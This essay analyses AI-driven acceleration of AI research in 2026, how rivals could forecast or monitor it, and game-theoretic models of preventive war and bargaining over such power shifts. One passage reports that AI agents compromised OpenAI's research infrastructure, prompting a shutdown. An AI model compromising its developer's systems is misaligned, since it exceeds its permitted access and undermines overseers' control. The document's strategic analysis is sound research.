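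Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has the most detail. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, since people still chose most of the goals and reviewing so much code had become a bottleneck.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its value. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and that much of the extra code may be low-value work that nobody would have bothered with before.

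Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower, since METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and question wording of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

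Tests of the models avoid the problem of self-assessment but cover narrower work. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the multiple itself, and Anthropic cautions against expecting real training runs to speed up 52-fold.

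A harder question is whether AI can decide what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work where a person had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. It judged Mythos Preview's choice to be better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

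Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held generally, a researcher would have to go wrong at about two-thirds of such moments for Claude to make the better choice half the time. The improvement over five months is evidence of progress, but the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

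Claude did much better when people supplied the question and a way to score the answer. In one AI safety experiment, Anthropic wanted to know how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves. Their method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

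By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to the company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Campbell (2026) also reports the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI's main figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of combined agent running time for every eight hours of human work. The total adds up the hours of agents running at the same time, including those launched by other agents, and an hour counts equally whether the agent solves a problem or makes no progress. The figure therefore does not mean that AI did three-quarters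 of the research.

OpenAI's other figures show how much the agents still depended on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so AI cannot account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028.

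### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers four times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than four times, because experiments and chips do not speed up to match. Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress vary widely. METR's July note offers a guess of about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times, and interprets the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight. In April, Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it was seeing, or about 40 times.

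The last column extends each estimate to the tenfold pace, by assuming that each further doubling of progress requires the same multiple again.

| Estimate | Gain in researchers' speed that doubles progress | Gain that makes progress ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 64 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 210 times |
| AI Futures Project model | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Anthropic in April 2026 | 40 times | 210,000 times |

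A workforce of millions of AI researchers might reach even the third figure, unless the limits on experiments tighten as the number of researchers grows. Anthropic's April figure already looks too pessimistic. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible.

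METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier results understated its progress.

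METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and says METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

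Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. The current speedup is still far too small to turn a short lead into dominance. If progress were twice as fast as before, a six-month lead would equal only about a year of progress at the old pace.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. They also assume that a given percentage rise in research effort eventually produces an equal rise in efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. For progress to keep accelerating, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort,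 which means about 15% more effort per point.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If research effort rose fourfold over that period, as the staff estimate suggests, each point corresponded to a 9% gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point appeared to be rising.

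That conclusion could easily change with better data. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. That estimate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would exceed it. If staff had really become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, below either threshold.

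Such an acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as fast at messier ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term. A narrow acceleration could still produce far better cyberweapons, but it would improve conventional weapons less.

### What the company figures say about r

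The company figures mainly concern how much research effort AI adds, but r also depends on how quickly that effort runs into diminishing returns. If AI gives a company four times as much research labour and progress nearly doubles, that is some evidence about λ, the immediate effect of adding researchers, but almost none about β, the rate at which improvements become harder to find. A company could double its pace this year whether r is 0.8 or 1.5, and the difference would not show until the easy improvements ran out.

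METR's assessment comes closer because it measures the progress of the models. But Anthropic kept adding chips during the period, and r concerns what happens when the supply of chips is fixed. To estimate r directly, outsiders would need to know how fast each company's algorithms are improving and how it divides its research budget among staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on AI labour, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

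## How far ahead rivals can see a shift coming

A rival can prepare for a power shift, bargain over it or try to stop it only if it sees the shift coming. Rivals can see some causes of AI progress long in advance. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, uses as much electricity as a small city and shows up in satellite photographs. But a better training method may begin as a few lines of code that only one company's researchers have seen.

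### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and used a measure called loss to track how well each predicted text it had not seen. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss fell along smooth curves as the models got more computing power, data or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A developer could therefore run cheap tests on small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

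Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted an equation to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed one that had four times as many parameters and used about as much computing power to train, because Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as much text.

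Suppose a developer had trained a model with ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla on ten times as much text, using 100 times the computing power. Chinchilla's scaling equation predicts that the loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.81, which raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from about 14% to 16%. A rival government that knew this in advance still could not have worked out whether the new model could write a cyberweapon.

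One difficulty is that small gains in reliability can produce large changes in ability. If a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 200. At 99%, it will succeed in about three attempts in five. A second difficulty is that these equations cover only a model's initial training on text. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and from letting models reason at length before they answer.

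### Trends in test results

Forecasters therefore also extrapolate from what models can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

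METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that this change alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the figure at about 3.6 months by November.

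These differences greatly affect a forecast. In late 2025 the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The last column shows the time horizon the best model would have a year later at each doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 165 days | 4.6 times | 23 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
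| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours |

Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, so the two faster estimates came closest. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power, but the slowdown has not yet appeared.

The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 hours to 66, which covers about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Its newer tests include much longer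 tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training improved by only 6 points a year. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and assumed 6 points a year would have expected a score of 142 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, a level the slower trend would not have reached until late 2029. Scaling laws did not predict this change, because it came from a new way of training.

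The trend may have changed again. At 14 points a year, the best score would have risen from Claude Fable 5's score to about 168 in five months. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. The 90% interval for an individual score can be six or seven points wide, so two strong models are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. A rival would need to see several more releases to be sure.

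A rival would also have to judge how well such scores reflect useful ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the speedup since 2024 may be smaller for tasks where a computer cannot easily check the answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. METR's latest tests had a similar result for work that depends on judgement. Much military planning is work of this kind, so a steep rise in scores might overstate a shift in military power, except in hacking, where success is easy to check.

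### Watching data centres

Growth in computing power is much easier to follow. Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then looks for permits and any figures the owners have released. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff recognise an AI data centre from above by its cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation. The chips produce so much heat that most sites need rows of large cooling units outside or on the roof.

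The cooling units make it possible to estimate the power of the computers inside:

computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. To estimate computing performance from power, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from sales estimates, as it did for Huawei's Horinger site, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale.

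Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled about every nine months, so an error of that size equals four to five months of growth. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is much wider, spanning 15 months of progress.

The errors can be larger when observers misread what they see. Epoch AI's cooling model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because staff had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing chips may be at small sites.

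The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that lists of data centres compiled from announcements and news reports vary in quality, so independent checks matter. Permits are often the best guide to what a company plans to build next. Applications for gas turbines and generators can include blueprints and the number of buildings, and grid operators announce large new customers. Big projects are also hard to hide because they cost so much. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks.

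Public records give China a better view of American construction than the United States has of Chinese construction. Many American local governments publish their permits online, while publication varies much more elsewhere. Chinese operators also often put their substations inside buildings, where satellite images don't show them. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Horinger is about four times its lowest. Government satellites and spies can presumably narrow such ranges, but China, which is more likely to fear its rival's lead in chips, can learn a great deal without them.

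Data centre construction gives rivals a year or more of notice. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, so most of its coverage extends only two or three years ahead. Plans change even within that period, as when work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site stopped in January 2025. Rivals who know where a data centre is may still not know who will use it, because AI companies often rent computing power under secret contracts.

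### Published timetables

AI companies also announce what they expect to achieve. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says it met that goal. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

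A government would be unwise to ignore such dates, although the company chooses and defines the goal and decides whether it has been met. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to the 18 months between September 2026 and OpenAI's next deadline, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

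That range is too wide for planning a response to a takeoff that might last months. Problems inside a company can also move the date. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a system it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Even if an announcement came on schedule, a rival would learn little from it about how much faster research would then become.

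### What stays inside the laboratory

The most important advances may never appear in a released product. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some staff want to reserve future models this powerful for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

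METR's time horizons and the Epoch index mostly cover released models, so if companies stopped releasing their best models, these public trend lines would flatten just as the gap between public and private AI grew. A rival that relied on them might conclude that progress was slowing and watch less closely at the worst time.

Secrecy is incomplete, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof's publication in November 2026 revealed a great deal about what the model could do. The number of people who spoke to Mills also suggests that a foreign intelligence service could learn that such models exist. It would have more trouble learning how they would perform in a military operation that nobody has yet asked them to plan.

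Even official disclosures come late. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, but they became public only on 9 November, after Anthropic had reviewed and edited the text. This seven-week delay matters little at the old pace of AI development, but at ten times that pace it would cover what used to be more than 15 months of progress.

New training methods are even harder to observe, because a company can use them to make each chip several times as productive without changing the outside of the building. A rival that counted every chip correctly could still underestimate effective compute by a large factor. It might notice when a released model was unusually capable or cheap to run, but by then the company would have had the method for months.

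The start of a feedback loop may be hard to recognise, even for insiders. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research, but the margin was very small. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months after the July date.

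According to Lorica, METR's measurements put Anthropic's pace of model improvement at 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests. METR says that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. A rival that stole all of this evidence might still not know whether a feedback loop had begun.

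OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a rule could help rivals learn of that progress sooner, but they could not learn more from the disclosures than the companies themselves know.

### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters with all the public evidence have still tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) made the largest errors. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Most forecasters expected the best model to reach a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

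Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most but also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he made such errors because he put too much weight on a return to the slower progress of earlier years and misjudged what a small rise from a low score means. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

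Forecasters have been worst at predicting when breakthroughs will come, which matters if a decisive strategic advantage would depend on one. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, 28 years ahead of that estimate. According to Todd, AI also seems to have solved another in September, although formal validation could take several years. Todd's forecast had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

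Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best result was 40.7%, and the forecasts for two tests of programming and computer use were fairly close. But forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, were 20 percentage points too low. That error is especially important because hacking is one of the most likely ways AI could affect a war at short notice.

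Forecasts can fail even a year ahead when the trend is changing. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a January 2026 forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores, but most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. Military power depends on both the technology and its adoption, so forecasters will not necessarily underestimate a shift in military power by as much as they did test scores.

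### How much warning each route gives

A rival could see a shift based on computing power in time to act. It would learn of most large sites at least a year before they opened, and its estimates of their computing power would be off by no more than several months' growth. If the shift took five or ten years, the rival could forecast the next two or three in some detail and revise its forecast as new sites appeared. It might still be unable to match the buildup, as China's shortage of advanced chips shows.

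Governments have known for years that self-improvement might happen, and OpenAI has published a date for an important step towards it, but they may not learn that it has begun until much of the acceleration is over. The growth model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much time they would have left. Suppose that AI has taken over the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and a rival takes 3.7 months to find out that the pace of progress has doubled. That was the delay between Anthropic's July models and METR's published judgement of them. The table keeps the ratio r at its central estimate of about 1.4 and varies λ, which measures how much extra researchers speed up progress.

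| λ | Time until the pace has doubled | Time until it is ten times faster | Warning before the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9.5 months | 17 months | 4 months |
| 1.0 | 13 months | 23 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.6 | 21 months | 37 months | 13 months |

In the first two cases, the warning is too short for a rival to build even the quickest large data centre, though it could still respond with theft, sabotage, diplomacy or its existing chips. It would have even less time if the pace jumped abruptly when AI first took over the research. Anthropic may already have doubled its pace, but it kept adding chips, and people still direct most of its research, so the period measured in the table has not necessarily begun.

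Counting chips also gives some warning of self-improvement, because a laboratory needs chips to run automated researchers and test their ideas. If the research requires large experiments, the leading laboratory's progress will stay roughly in line with its computing power, and a rival that can see its data centres will have a fair idea of how fast it is moving. But if researchers can do without large experiments, a laboratory could become many times faster without any change that a satellite would detect.

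## Whether foresight makes preventive action more or less likely

A state that discovers a power shift only after it has happened has little reason to go to war over it. In the running example, war is worth 0.5 to the declining state while its chance of winning is 0.6. Once that chance has fallen to 0.1, war is worth nothing because the losses from fighting cancel out the expected gain, so the state would do better to accept bad terms. If the state foresees the shift, it can attack while war is still worth 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that even the attempt to build an AI superweapon could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

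But early warning also gives the two sides time to negotiate, and a rising state that knows its rival is watching may decide not to provoke it. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the evidence is, whether better evidence will arrive in time, and whether the rising state could stop if it wanted to.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The earlier calculations treated the shift as certain. Suppose instead that both states think it will happen with probability q, and that it would happen at once. Both are very patient, so anything the rising state concedes beforehand hardly matters. If the shift comes, the rising state will leave its rival at most 0.2. If it doesn't, the rival can get as much as 0.7. The best peaceful prospect for the declining state is therefore

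0.2q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.5q.

This is less than the 0.5 it expects from war today if q is above 0.4, and then no bargain exists.

When the shared belief is 0.2, peace is worth up to 0.6 to the declining state, so a settlement is possible. If new evidence raises the belief to 0.6, peace is worth at most 0.4, and the rising state can no longer offer enough to prevent an attack. Evidence that lowers the belief back to 0.2 makes a settlement possible again. Neither state's military strength or intentions change in either case.

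The table shows the probability above which no bargain exists, for a state that has a 60% chance of winning today.

| Chance of winning after the shift | War costs each side 0.05 | War costs each side 0.10 | War costs each side 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | never | never |
| 30% | 33% | 67% | never |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0% | 17% | 33% | 67% |

If the shift would also let the rising state win without any loss to itself, as with a decisive strategic advantage, the 33% in the middle column falls to 29%.

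These thresholds assume that the declining state gets the whole bargaining surplus. If the two states share it equally, the 40% threshold falls to 20%. If the rising state makes every demand, as in Fearon's version, very patient states will fight over any chance of a shift.

Better evidence sometimes shows that there is nothing to fear, so it does not raise fears on average. If the two states initially put the probability of the shift at 0.2, they will not fight while they remain ignorant, but learning the truth will lead to war in the 20% of cases where the shift is coming. If they start at 0.6, ignorance always leads to war, and learning the truth prevents it in 40% of cases. Better forecasting is therefore more dangerous among governments that now doubt a takeoff than among those that already fear one.

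Partial evidence can be worse than either ignorance or full knowledge. Suppose a state puts the probability of the shift at 0.2, and a test of a new model will either raise that estimate to 0.5 or rule out the shift. The test must raise the estimate in 40% of cases for the average to stay at 0.2. If no better evidence is coming, all of those cases end in war, and in half of them the shift would never have happened.

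*Peaceful Uncertainty* criticizes most models of the commitment problem for assuming that states foresee power shifts. If states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This finding is less reassuring for AI than for economic growth, because forecasters who extrapolated from the past have usually underestimated AI progress. Governments that do the same may stay calm until quite late and then change their minds abruptly.

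### If the rising state can choose not to build

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government decides to make, whereas the discussion so far has treated the shift as outside either state's control. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. But if a rival might miss the investment, the government may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

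The running example shows how likely detection must be to deter a build-up. Suppose that in peacetime each state's share matches its chance of winning a war. The weaker state has 0.4 now and would have 0.9 after a successful build-up, which would use up 0.05. The builder ends up with 0.85 if its rival misses the build-up, but only 0.25 if the rival discovers it and attacks, which is worse than if it had never started. On average, the weaker state gains by building unless its rival has at least a 75% chance of finding out in time.

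Suspicion can lead to preventive action, as it did in the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The invading governments feared hidden weapons programmes, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons they had feared.

This theory partly fits AI. Since data centres are easier to see than new training methods, the theory implies that a shift based on self-improvement is more dangerous than one based on chips. It also assumes that a government can give up the build-up without losing too much. This is doubtful for AI, because companies build data centres mainly to make money, and a government that stopped them to satisfy a rival would lose economic growth as well as military strength. The United States has built its large lead in chips openly. Either its rivals do not expect this lead to become decisive, or American leaders do not believe that anyone would go to war to prevent it.

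### Waiting for better evidence

Intelligence services see only part of what a rival is doing, and see it late. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can work towards nuclear weapons while another watches with imperfect information. If the two have no agreement, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Because luck partly determines when the programme advances and when the watcher finds out, some programmes succeed by surprise, some cause a crisis over suspected progress, and some may provoke a war by mistake. Bas and Coe find that, historically, a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain how most such confrontations developed and ended.

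The earlier example shows why waiting can make sense even for a frightened state. If the declining state puts the probability of the shift at 0.6 and has to decide today, no bargain exists. If it expects reliable warning before the shift, it can wait, then fight and get 0.5 if the shift is coming, or get up to 0.7 if it isn't. Waiting is then worth up to 0.58, and it is better than attacking today as long as the chance of missing the warning is below 44%. That chance must be below 17% if the state puts the probability of the shift at 0.8, and below 7% at 0.9.

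Good monitoring can therefore postpone an attack, and prevent it altogether if the feared shift never comes. A country worried about its rival's chips can wait, because it will see new data centres being built. It has less reason to wait if it is worried about self-improvement. Even Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence on their acceleration, so a foreign government might well fail to recognise a takeoff in time. A government already nearly certain that one was coming would have a motive to strike years early.

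Bas and Coe also conclude that better monitoring of a nuclear programme, or measures that slow it down, may encourage states to pursue weapons. One possible reason is that a rival that trusts its monitoring waits longer before acting, which makes the early stages of a programme safer for the state pursuing it. Good satellite coverage could have the same effect on AI. A rival might tolerate a build-up of chips because it expects to notice the dangerous stage, then miss that stage because it happens inside buildings, where satellites can't see it.

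Foresight also affects the timing of agreements. In later work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that they are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the rival thinks the programme is close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, and a state that breaks it faces immediate conflict, not just sanctions. But a state that expects a generous late offer will turn down the early one and keep building.

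An AI leader could reason the same way, and with AI the two sides might never reach the late deal. If self-improvement gave a rival only a few months of warning, the two governments would have only those months to negotiate an agreement that took years for nuclear weapons.

### Bargaining over AI capability itself

Fearon pointed out that a rising state could also avoid a war by giving up some of its future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states do not always do this. In his model, two states divide both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. If both have complete information, they never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. A rising state could break a promise about territory once it is strong, but giving up weapons now limits how strong it becomes.

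In the example where the states are very patient and the shift is certain, the rising state has to limit its growth so that its rival's chance of winning falls only to 0.4 instead of 0.1. It gives up more than half of the shift, but it can then expect 0.5 from a war, compared with 0.3 from a war today. Both sides are therefore willing to make the deal.

Chadefaux gives many cases of states bargaining over power. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal of bargaining power once its missiles became operational, and it settled the crisis with the United States by negotiating over the missiles. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to pull back ten kilometres along the whole border with Germany, but Germany declared war on France four days later. German leaders feared Russia's growth, which no French concession could change.

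Chadefaux thinks bargaining can still fail and lead to war because of complications such as third parties, domestic politics, or one state caring more about the future than the other. Bargaining is also harder when the same resource provides both wealth and power. In his basic model, weapons are useful only for fighting, so a country that gives them up becomes weaker but not poorer. Giving up AI chips would make it poorer too, because they are useful for almost everything.

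This assumption probably fits AI worst. Complete information is also unrealistic, although governments can at least count chips and move them. A leader can reduce the gap by sharing a training method with its rival, but it would still know the method itself.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that such a bargain would be difficult to verify because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. This might let governments limit military systems without giving up the civilian benefits. It would do less to limit general AI research, which can produce better weapons later even if every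 system involved is civilian.

### Long ambiguity or fast, visible progress

The same collection contains two opposing views on whether it would be better for AGI to come quickly. In "Racing Toward Clarity", the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms itself for safety makes other states feel less safe. If those states cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst. Kreps cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

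Kreps would therefore prefer fast progress that rivals can observe. She also thinks AGI could reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to forecast how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or whether a proxy war would escalate. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, the governments would be less likely to misread each other. She acknowledges that such systems could make errors, which could build up if leaders trusted the systems too much.

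Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that progress is moderately transparent, so that rival governments could see test results and the scale of training and computing power, but not the models' inner details. Both assumptions have become harder to defend, because OpenAI aims to automate AI research far sooner than that and the leading companies keep their strongest models private. If AGI is only a few years away, the ambiguous period that Kreps fears will be short whatever governments do, but also less transparent than she assumes.

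Kreps's argument is mainly about misperception. Shared, accurate forecasts would prevent wars that start by mistake, such as those in the example where a test raised belief to 0.5 and the shift never came, but not a war over a shift that both sides correctly expected. If every forecasting system predicted that one country would soon dominate the other, the shared belief would be close to 1, far above the 0.4 at which bargaining fails. A faster shift would also leave less time for concessions. Her advice is good if AGI will have little effect on the balance of power, because quick progress would then end groundless fears. If the effect will be large, speed and clarity together are the conditions under which the commitment problem becomes severe.

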